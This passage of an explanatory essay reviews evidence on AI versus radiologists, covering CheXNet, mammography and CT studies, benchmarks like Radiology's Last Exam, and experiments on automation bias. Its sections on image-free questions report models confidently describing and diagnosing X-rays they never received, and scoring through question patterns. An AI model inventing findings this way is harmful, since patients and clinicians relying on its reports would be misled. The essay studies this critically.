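CheXNet, the Stanford system behind Ng's announcement of November 2017, shows how much can depend on these choices. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (*CheXNet*, 2017) trained a 121-layer neural network on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, and the network calculated a probability of pneumonia. (Langlotz, whose counter-forecast became a slogan two years later, co-wrote the paper.) Four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labelled 420 test images.

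The team had no independent record of who really had pneumonia. Instead, it treated each reader's answers in turn as the truth, scoring CheXNet against each of the four radiologists, and each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387. The team estimated the difference at 0.051, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.084, so the advantage was statistically significant but may have been very small. One of the four radiologists scored 0.442, slightly above CheXNet.

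These scores measure agreement. The radiologists' low average means that they often disagreed about which X-rays showed pneumonia, which often looks vague and similar to other conditions. A program that learned an intermediate definition of pneumonia could agree with each radiologist more than they agreed with one another, without being right about more patients. F1 also depends on how common the disease is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, Reader A in the mammography example would have an F1 of 0.18 in the screening programme and 0.67 in the clinic where cancer is ten times as common.

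The comparison also gave radiologists only the frontal view and no patient history. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged both limits, noting that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view and that earlier research had found radiologists do worse without a history. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, while the radiologists worked at another institution. These conditions all favoured CheXNet. Even so, Stanford's announcement, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (Kubota, 2017), described the system as better than "expert radiologists working alone".

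Critics focused on the labels in ChestX-ray14. Its creators had used software to extract up to 14 findings from each written report, and nobody had checked the labels against the images. HackerNoon's *Will the computer see you now?* pointed out that four of the categories overlap, since pneumonia is a kind of consolidation, which is a kind of infiltration, and radiologists may not separate either from atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). Oakden-Rayner, the Australian radiologist who had advised Ng's worried trainee, looked at the images. Most of those labelled emphysema showed air trapped under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema), not the lung disease, according to Health Imaging's *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think*. The software had presumably matched the word "emphysema" in the reports.

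Some labels were correct but still misleading. A collapsed lung is dangerous mainly before treatment, but many X-rays with that label show patients already treated with a chest drain. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022) includes research in which a network like CheXNet reached an AUC of 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain but only 0.77 on those without.

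These errors do not directly explain why CheXNet beat the radiologists on pneumonia, because the radiologists labelled those 420 images afresh. They matter more for the paper's results on all 14 findings, which the team measured against the extracted labels. Oakden-Rayner suggested having experts check a smaller set of images to be used only for testing. Google did something similar on a larger scale, with radiologists visually reviewing about 37,000 images from ChestX-ray14 and an Indian hospital group, according to *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*.

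### Breast screening: test sets and real decisions

AI did better against radiologists in early reader studies of mammography than it had in CheXNet's. *Artificial intelligence in breast imaging* describes one mammography study in which the software alone had an AUC of 0.940, compared with 0.810 for radiologists alone and 0.881 for radiologists using the software.

In 2021 Karoline Freeman and colleagues published a systematic review in the BMJ of 12 studies of AI in breast screening, covering 131,822 women. Five were small laboratory comparisons with a total of 1,086 women, 520 of whom had cancer, and in all five the AI was more accurate than a single radiologist. Three much larger studies compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in real screening of 79,910 women, 1,878 of whom had cancer. In these studies, 34 of the 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist,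 and all 36 were less accurate than the joint decision of two or more.

Nearly half the women in the small studies had cancer, compared with about 2% in the large ones. Freeman and colleagues judged the small studies to be at high risk of bias and a poor guide to real screening. European programmes usually rely on double reading, in which two radiologists interpret each mammogram, so a system that replaces the whole process has to outperform their joint decision.

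The large studies were biased too, but in favour of the radiologists, because the radiologists' decisions had determined which women had a biopsy and follow-up for interval cancers lasted only 12 months. The count of 34 out of 36 also exaggerates how weak AI was at the time, since most of the 36 systems were entries in one public programming competition, not products on sale. Still, the review was a fair summary of the evidence in 2021, the year of Hinton's first deadline. AI did better than radiologists in laboratory tests, but usually worse than they had done in their actual work.

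Mammography software has improved since then. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field went from proof of concept to randomised trials within a decade. Those trials are better evidence about screening than any further reader study would be.

### Accuracy at another hospital

A system's accuracy usually falls in external validation, which means testing it on data from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. In a 2022 review in Radiology: Artificial Intelligence, Alice Yu and colleagues compared internal and external results for 86 deep-learning algorithms. External performance was lower for 70 of them (81%). The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 49% of the algorithms, and at least 0.10 for 24%.

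In a 2018 study in PLOS Medicine, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

About a third of the Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia, but only about 1% of the NIH patients did. The team found that a network could identify an X-ray's source more than 99.9% of the time. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. A network can therefore get a good score partly by recognising the hospital, which doesn't help it detect pneumonia in the Indiana X-rays. When the researchers gave both training sources the same rate of pneumonia, the drop in performance on the Indiana X-rays disappeared.

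A radiologist who changes jobs also has to adjust to new scanners and patients, but is unlikely to treat the typeface of a hospital's image markers as evidence of pneumonia. Software can also become less accurate because of ordinary differences, such as a change in radiation dose, different timing of the contrast dye, or a population with more advanced disease.

Large and varied training sets seem to help. According to AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*, Merlin, a Stanford model for abdominal CT, was trained on more than six million images, nearly two million diagnosis codes and the accompanying reports, and its performance held up on more than 44,000 scans from elsewhere. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) reports that Merlin outperformed more specialised programs at the tasks they were built for.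 This result compares Merlin only with other software, so it doesn't show how Merlin compares with radiologists.

### Prostate MRI and pancreatic CT

Two large international studies by overlapping groups of researchers are among the strongest evidence that narrow AI tools can beat radiologists. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Anindo Saha and colleagues, The Lancet Oncology, 2024) compared an AI system with 62 radiologists on 400 prostate scans. The AI had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the radiologists. When its cut-off was set to match the radiologists' sensitivity of 89.4%, the AI produced half as many false positives as they did.

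The team then compared the same system with the readings radiologists had made during real care in 1,000 cases, which included the patients from the first comparison. With the AI's cut-off set to match the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.1%, specificity was nearly equal, at 68.9% for the AI and 69.0% for the radiologists, but the result did not pass the study's formal test for showing that the AI was no worse. In real care radiologists could consult colleagues and the patient's records, and the difference between the two comparisons suggests that this help roughly offset the AI's advantage in the laboratory.

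Natália Alves and colleagues used a similar design for pancreatic cancer in the PANORAMA study, which appeared in the same journal in 2025. On CT scans from 391 patients, the AI's AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for 68 radiologists. Pancreatic cancer is easy to miss while it is small, so a gain of this size could matter to patients. But the readers knew they were looking for pancreatic cancer. In a hospital, the same scan might have been ordered because of a kidney stone, and the radiologist would have to check the pancreas along with everything else.

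These studies show more convincingly than CheXNet did that AI beats radiologists on a defined image task (claim 1). Their reference answers did not depend on the opinions of the radiologists being tested, the groups of radiologists were large, and the AI won by clear margins.

### DAMO RADAR: 146 conditions on one scan

AI tools that look for only a few conditions leave most of an abdominal CT unread. Alibaba's DAMO RADAR, described in Science on 18 September 2026, covers 146 conditions on contrast-enhanced scans.

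Its developers trained it on more than 400,000 examinations and the reports doctors had already written about them, according to the developers' own summary, *RADAR*. Earlier image-and-text models learned to match a whole picture with a whole caption, which works poorly for CT. A scan may contain hundreds of slices, a small tumour occupies only a few of them, and the report covers a dozen organs, so matching the scan to the report does little to show which sentence describes which spot. In 快科技's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026), Zhang Jianpeng, one of the developers, attributes the problem to the sparse signal in CT data.

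The solution is to match images with text one organ at a time. Software first outlines each organ in the three-dimensional scan and splits the report into passages about each one. The model converts the image of an organ, such as the liver, and the passage about it into two lists of numbers. Training makes these lists more alike when they belong to the same patient and less alike when they do not. The trained model can then compare a new patient's liver with a sentence describing a disease and use the closeness of the match as the score for that disease. *RADAR* reports 15 million pairs of organ images and text, or about 37 for each examination.

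*Large-scale and Fine-grained Vision-language Pre-training for Enhanced CT Image Understanding* (2025), which shares an author with the new system, introduced an earlier version of this method. It lists as a drawback the extra processing needed to outline organs and divide reports. The alternative is to train a separate model for each disease, which Alibaba, quoted by 澎湃新闻, says relies heavily on manual annotation and usually takes two years per model. But a model trained on reports cannot easily learn about abnormalities that radiologists tend to miss, because those are not in the reports.

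The model had an AUC of 0.904 on emergency patients with acute abdominal pain, a setting outside its training data, compared with an average of 0.913 on routine examinations, according to 陈 (2026), in *一个模型能看超146种病！阿里巴巴达摩院医疗AI登上《科学》*. The drop of 0.009 is smaller than those Yu and colleagues found, but the emergency test covered a narrower set of problems, and the two figures are not strictly comparable.

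The team recruited 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, 11 senior and 15 junior. They and the model read scans from 300 patients. 澎湃新闻 reported that the model's average performance was better than that of 23 of the radiologists. The other three, all senior, did slightly better than the model.

This is the most important result so far for the 2016 forecasts, because reading an abdominal CT is close to the open-ended search that Hinton's critics said software could not do. It came about five weeks before Hinton's longer deadline of October 2026. But it covers only one type of scan, and 146 conditions are a small fraction of the nearly 20,000 terms in Langlotz's catalogue. The average can also hide weak results on some conditions, and 300 patients include very few examples of the rare ones.

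The design probably favoured the AI somewhat. As 澎湃新闻 notes, doctors making a real diagnosis would also consider the patient's complaints, history and laboratory results. For example, a radiologist told that a patient has lost weight and become jaundiced would look closely at the pancreas and bile ducts. The list of 146 conditions also helps the model, because its developers chose the list. But they have released the code and the trained model, so other hospitals can test it on their own patients.

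The team also had the radiologists read with the model's prompts. Their sensitivity rose by about 10%, and the average time per case fell by 30.7%. In some tests, junior radiologists with AI had higher sensitivity than senior ones. A gain in sensitivity is less useful if false alarms also rise. Separate experiments have studied how doctors respond to correct and incorrect advice.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) write in *Super-Generalist* that broad models often fail to capture fine details of anatomy and lesions, and they propose combining broad and specialist models. Alibaba similarly says that the strength of single-disease tools is precision, while that of general tools is coverage.

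### General-purpose models and Radiology's Last Exam

DAMO RADAR is built specifically for medical images. General-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini have done much worse than it in comparisons with radiologists, but they are improving faster.

Early results on published quiz cases were encouraging. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* reports that newer models did better than those of a year before on 95 questions from the Radiological Society of North America's meetings. OpenAI's o1 scored 59%, which was not statistically different from expert radiologists' score. But companies train these models on text and images from the internet, which may include published quiz cases and their answers.

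Suvrankar Datta and colleagues at Ashoka University in India avoided this problem by keeping their cases private. For the first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, in September 2025, radiologists from several institutions contributed difficult cases, and two experienced radiologists chose 50 of them (24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays). Each had a single clear diagnosis that an expert could reach from the image alone. The team ran reverse image searches to check that none of the images was public. Readers saw one image with no patient history and had to name the most specific diagnosis. They earned one point for an exact answer and half a point for a partly correct one.

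Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, and four trainees averaged 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29%, OpenAI's o3 at 23%, Grok-4 at 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 1%. More reasoning barely improved GPT-5's score. In a separate run, it scored 25% at low effort and 26% at high effort, while its average response time rose from 10 seconds to 66.

The team also examined GPT-5's errors. In one case it missed a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. It described multiple cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. In another case it listed signs of over-inflated lungs but concluded that the chest X-ray was normal.

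This design favours radiologists because the organisers picked cases that experts can solve at a glance, and left out those that have several plausible diagnoses or need other tests. This excluded any disease that software might detect but humans cannot see. The cases were also much harder than a normal day's work, as the trainees' 45% shows, so the results do not imply that GPT-5 would misread 70% of ordinary scans. The lack of patient history put radiologists at a disadvantage, but a smaller one because the organisers had chosen cases that did not need it. With only four radiologists and 50 cases, the exact human score is uncertain, but its confidence interval (75% to 90%) is far above that of any model.

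The gap narrowed quickly, as the best AI score almost doubled in about three months. On 20 November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 51% on the same 50 cases through its web interface. Through the programming interface, with more reasoning, it averaged 57% over three runs (range 52% to 60%). It identified an inflamed appendix that GPT-5 had mistaken for a bowel obstruction called intussusception.

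Version 2.0 followed in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. Under its new scoring, readers rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A high-confidence answer earns full points if correct and loses the same number if wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

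The models rank differently on raw accuracy, where Gemini 3 Pro came first among them and nearly matched the radiologists. A reader can do well on accuracy but score few points, because confident wrong answers lose points. For example, a reader that answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 51% right would gain points on 102 cases and lose them on 98, for a net score of 40 out of 2,000. If it could tell which answers were wrong and withheld them, it would score about 1,000.

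The Decoder reports that several models would have done much better if they had declined to answer more often. The worst at this were open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and models trained specifically for medicine. They answered nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at identifying cases to pass to a human.

The new scoring favours radiologists, who have practised admitting doubt throughout their careers, but it is reasonable because a hospital that wanted AI to read some scans without a radiologist would need to know which scans to trust it with. If doctors were going to check every answer anyway, raw accuracy would matter more, and the remaining gap in accuracy on difficult single images is small. The lab plans to add new models as companies release them. Gemini 3 Pro almost doubled the best score in a few months,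 so the lead that radiologists held in the first results may not last long.

Evidence from companies on the newest models deserves more caution. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) shows GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 missing a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, that Harrison.ai's own model finds, but Harrison.ai sells that model and chose the example. The company is more open about the limits of its larger test, RadBench. Many of the images came from a public teaching collection that has since closed, and only 69 cases remain usable for open-ended questions, which the company considers too few for an unbiased comparison.

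### Descriptions of X-rays that nobody supplied

GPT-5 reported nonexistent kidney cysts in a real image, but general-purpose models also describe images they were never given. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them without the pictures to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All the models confidently described visual details, on average more than 60% of the time, without indicating that anything was missing. Adding the kind of instructions that testers commonly use raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

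Many of the invented findings were serious. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five types of medical image without providing any image, repeating the test 200 times for each type. The model reported diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, far more often than normal results. If a patient's upload fails or a hospital's software loses an image, the model could diagnose a serious disease without having received an image.

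Some of AI's victories over radiologists may not reflect skill at reading images. *ReXVQA* (2025) introduced about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored 83.24% and the best radiologist 77.27%, which the paper called the first time AI had consistently surpassed experts at interpreting chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues later trained a small language model that cannot process images on the benchmark's public questions, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading model and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

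A program that has never processed an X-ray cannot be better than a radiologist at interpreting one. It must have learned from patterns in the questions which answers tend to be correct. The format put the radiologists at a disadvantage because they had no chance to study more than half a million of these questions first. MedGemma may well have used the images, but its score is not evidence that it reads X-rays better than doctors.

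Leading models showed the same weakness on six other benchmarks, three of them medical, keeping on average 70% to 80% of their normal scores without any images. The researchers then removed every question that any of three models could answer without the image, about three quarters of the total. GPT-5.1's score on one medical benchmark fell from 65.5% to 41.1% after this removal. The procedure itself caused part of the drop, because it removed questions that the model had answered correctly. Asadi and colleagues argue that ordinary scores often cannot show whether models used the images, not that models never use them.

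Changing the image while keeping the question the same gives a more direct answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. If a question asked about fluid around the lungs and the patient had it, the team swapped in an X-ray from a patient without it. A system that relies on the image should change its answer. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes every time, whichever X-ray it received. Four systems did respond to the image, but kept about half of their correct answers after the swap. (Gemma, a Google model, did better when the team replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat. It usually responded, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".)

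A system that kept its answer after the swap may have misread the second X-ray rather than ignored the image. One of the four systems received no text and could only have used the image, yet it still kept about 40% of its answers. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50%, which is chance level, and 73%. These models are smaller than the ones at the top of Radiology's Last Exam, so the result does not apply to the best commercial systems.

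Newer tests try to rule out lucky answers by also checking how a model reached them. In *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026), a model has to navigate a complete examination as a radiologist would. Under the strict scoring for 495 brain MRI cases, naming the right tumour counts only if the model also picks out slices that pass through it in all three planes. In *ClinEdge* (October 2026), a benchmark of unusual real cases, experts review how each system interpreted the images and fail a correct choice if it came from a wrong reading.

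## Experiments on radiologists working with AI

Langlotz argued that even if a tool finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists only 90%, radiologists will catch some that it misses. How many they catch depends on whether they and the tool tend to miss the same ones. The final result also depends on what radiologists do when their reading differs from the tool's.

Suppose an AI tool misses 50 out of 1,000 nodules and a radiologist misses 100. If their misses are independent, the radiologist also misses 10% of the tool's 50, so 5 nodules go undetected by both. If the radiologist misses everything the tool misses, all 50 go undetected, and the radiologist adds nothing. Real pairs probably fall in between, since a faint nodule beside a blood vessel is hard for anyone to see. In Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the Dutch researcher Sarah Verboom reports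 some overlap of this kind, with radiologists making more mistakes on the mammograms about which an AI program was less certain.

The figure of 5 also depends on the team keeping every correct finding. If misses are independent, the tool finds 95 nodules that the radiologist overlooked, and the radiologist finds 45 that the tool overlooked. Someone has to settle these 140 disagreements and separate the real nodules from false alarms. If the radiologist wrongly rejects half of the tool's 95 extra nodules, the team misses 52 or 53, slightly more than the tool alone. The radiologist may also drop some of the other 45 because the tool didn't mark them. Wrong rejections of the tool's findings may partly explain why older computer-aided detection improved accuracy so little in clinics.

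### Chest X-rays with and without AI advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how radiologists settle such disagreements. In their experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 former Stanford patients. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a network from the Stanford group behind CheXNet. It uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each finding, such as a 30% chance of airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung).

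Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. For each finding, they used a slider to give their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The team used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists never saw the same patient twice, so memory could not affect their answers, but the team could not observe how a doctor's judgment of a patient changed. In the second, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read X-rays of the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read X-rays of 50 patients without AI and then with it.

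Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai supplied the reference answers. A finding counted as present if the average probability they assigned to it exceeded 50%, so accuracy here means agreement with these specialists. This standard somewhat disadvantaged CheXpert, because the specialists had the clinical history and CheXpert did not.

CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' unaided judgements would have reached 0.88, so each contained information that the other lacked. But seeing the AI's probabilities did not make radiologists more accurate on average, even though it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. They also took 4% longer when they saw the probabilities. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

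Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. AI helped when it gave a finding a very low probability and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain and when the radiologist was already confident that the finding was absent.

A reader who weighed all the evidence correctly would not, on average, lose accuracy by receiving more of it. To find out where radiologists went wrong, the team fitted a model that uses odds (a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1):

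log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI gives that prediction to patients with the finding than to patients without it. An ideal reader would give the AI's prediction (b) and their own opinion (d) a weight of 1 each. Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own opinion. If a radiologist thinks a finding is 50% likely, and the AI's prediction is four times as common in patients who have it, the radiologist should move to 80%, assuming the two sources are independent. With a b of 0.26, the radiologist moves only to 59%.

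Underweighting the AI's predictions, which the team calls automation neglect, wastes good advice but doesn't explain why AI made some readings worse. A doctor who makes only this mistake still adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. Readings got worse because radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own impression, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding and the AI gives one patient a 40% chance of having it. On its own, that prediction is a reason to raise the estimate for that patient. But if the radiologist has already seen a worrying shadow, the AI's 40% takes the same shadow into account and may be a reason to lower the estimate. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates where an ideal reader would have lowered them.

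The team classified 22.5% of assessments as cases where this mistake pushed radiologists in the wrong direction, and error in those cases rose by about 4 percentage points. In another 52%, radiologists moved in the right direction but possibly too far, and error rose by about 3 points. In the remaining quarter, error fell by 9.5 points, which almost exactly offset the increases. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which combines a new experiment with a reanalysis of these data, also finds that people give AI advice too little weight.

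### Which radiologists gain

In the Agarwal experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI on the main findings. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to predict which radiologists AI would help, using data from 140 of the participants on 15 findings. They measured error as the difference between a radiologist's probability and the experts', on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of AI on individuals ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a deterioration of 1.3, which is considerable given that unaided errors ran from about 6 points for the best radiologist to 14 for the worst. On whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

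Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI before did not predict who would gain. Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more than strong ones, although many people assume that they do. Yu and colleagues show that researchers could easily reach that conclusion by mistake. A radiologist who happens to do badly on some unaided cases looks weak, and will probably do better on the same cases next time even if the AI contributes nothing. They therefore measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. When they used the same cases for both, a strong but false correlation appeared.

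The AI's accuracy on the individual case mattered more. When the AI's predicted probability was within 20 points of the experts', radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 17 points. Evidently, they could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data on all 227 radiologists and separated their accuracy from how well they judged it. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time and on average 90% confident is well calibrated. Better calibrated radiologists gained more from AI than others of similar accuracy, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar calibration. Both differences were small, at roughly half a percentage point of accuracy for a typical gap between radiologists in either measure. The average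 gain from AI was also small, with accuracy rising from 90.1% to 90.6%. The link with calibration lost statistical significance in several of Martin's checks, including one restricted to the 159 radiologists who never saw a patient twice, so it is promising but not a sound basis for choosing who should get AI.

Radiologists also differ in how they respond to AI outside the laboratory. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software for finding blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted almost all of them. The overall rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. The radiologists may have learned that the tool was good, or they may have started checking it less carefully, and we can't tell which from the rejection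 rate alone.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. They believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each one, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

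| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right after a wrong suggestion. The experiment compared good advice with bad advice but did not compare either with no advice, so it does not show whether AI helps on balance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions that experiments with a simulated system can't show how often doctors will make mistakes with a real product. A real product might make fewer errors, but doctors who had learned to rely on it might catch a smaller share of them.

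Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists trusted AI too much, while Agarwal and colleagues found that they trusted it too little. I think these findings are compatible because the two groups measured different things.

Agarwal's team compared radiologists with an ideal reader, who would also sometimes follow a wrong prediction. Dratsch's team counted how often radiologists answered wrongly when the advice was wrong. A radiologist can give AI too little weight overall and still be misled when it errs. The form of the advice may also matter, since a ready-made category is easier to adopt than a probability.

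*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI, including 14 on which the AI missed a cancer and 14 on which it raised a false alarm. When the AI missed the cancer, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. Langlotz expects radiologists to catch what the tool misses, but in this study using the tool made them worse at doing so. If the same proportional loss applied to his lung nodules, the radiologist would catch about 25 of the 45 that only a human would have found.

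False alarms can also mislead readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in the brain on 20 scans. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy artery, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 23% of the time, down from 63%. The rate for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group had only three readers, so the difference between them is suggestive at best.

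### Remedies and loss of skill

Kottler, the radiologist and AI executive, wants AI tools to report a confidence level with each answer, according to Knowable Magazine. Dratsch made a similar recommendation in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. The Agarwal experiment gives reason to doubt that this would help, because CheXpert already reported probabilities, and radiologists did worse when those probabilities indicated uncertainty.

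*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested uncertainty scores and explanations on experts in blood cells. The experts saw a cell, the model's answer and an uncertainty score, and then an explanation of what made the model uncertain. The score alone did not prevent overconfidence in the model. Adding the explanation increased the experts' trust in correct answers and reduced their trust in wrong answers marked as uncertain. The effect was mixed for wrong answers with low uncertainty, which are the errors doctors most need help with. At the radiologists' annual meeting in December 2026, researchers presented a mammography system that shows how reliable each of its answers is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the system had a sensitivity of 93%, but this does not by itself show that doctors use it any better.

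Another option is to change the reading order. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) proposes that trainees interpret an image before seeing the AI's assessment, so that they compare their reasoning with it. This probably has educational value, but it does not guarantee that they will use the advice well. In the Agarwal experiment, 35 radiologists read every case unaided before seeing the AI's predictions, and their readings were part of the data in which the team found both mistakes. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Some changed the category they had assigned because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

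Training might help, but a short introduction is evidently not enough. Agarwal and colleagues had shown participants 50 examples of the AI's output, explained its record and required them to pass a comprehension test. Kottler favours more specific instruction, such as telling radiologists that a certain tool will be wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. She would also monitor how often each radiologist agrees with the AI and speak to anyone who accepts 99% of the answers from a tool that is 95% accurate. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI, but its participants classified fictitious tissue samples, a task very different from a radiologist's daily work.

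Developers can also change the tool. *Automation bias in action* (2026) recommends choosing the AI's threshold to suit radiologists who read with its help, because their performance suffered when the AI missed cancers. That probably means accepting more false alarms so that the AI misses fewer cancers.

These remedies may not preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Yuichi Mori, one of its authors, told Scientific American that the finding needs confirmation and that there is no established solution to such deskilling. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule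 Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* examines the question in radiology, but it covers three senior radiologists, too few to show much about the profession. Wu worries more about "never-skilling", in which trainees who have always had AI never develop certain abilities.

### Sharing each case or dividing the cases

Testing the claim that a human with AI is always best requires comparing the pair with both the human alone and the AI alone. Radiologists often do better with AI than without it. DAMO RADAR's prompts raised radiologists' sensitivity and saved them time. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (2026) found the same for cancer that had spread to the liver, with no loss of specificity. In Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025) found that AI raised senior trainees' sensitivity from 55.4% to 64.1%, while the consultants'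 rise from 68.5% to 70.5% was not statistically significant. But *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), which pooled studies of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement from AI assistance for junior or senior radiologists.

Radiologists working with AI often do worse than the AI alone. In the early mammography study, radiologists did better with the software than without it, but the software alone did better still. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) reports a more mixed result from X-rays of children in whom one part of the bowel may have slid into another. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 81.7% and a specificity of 81.7%. Three radiologists using it had a sensitivity of 47.6%, slightly below their unaided result, but their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93%. Among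 100 children with the condition and 100 without it, the AI would find 82 cases and raise 18 false alarms, while the assisted radiologists would find 48 cases and raise 7 false alarms. The AI alone looks like the better first filter, because the condition is an emergency and doctors can check for it with an ultrasound.

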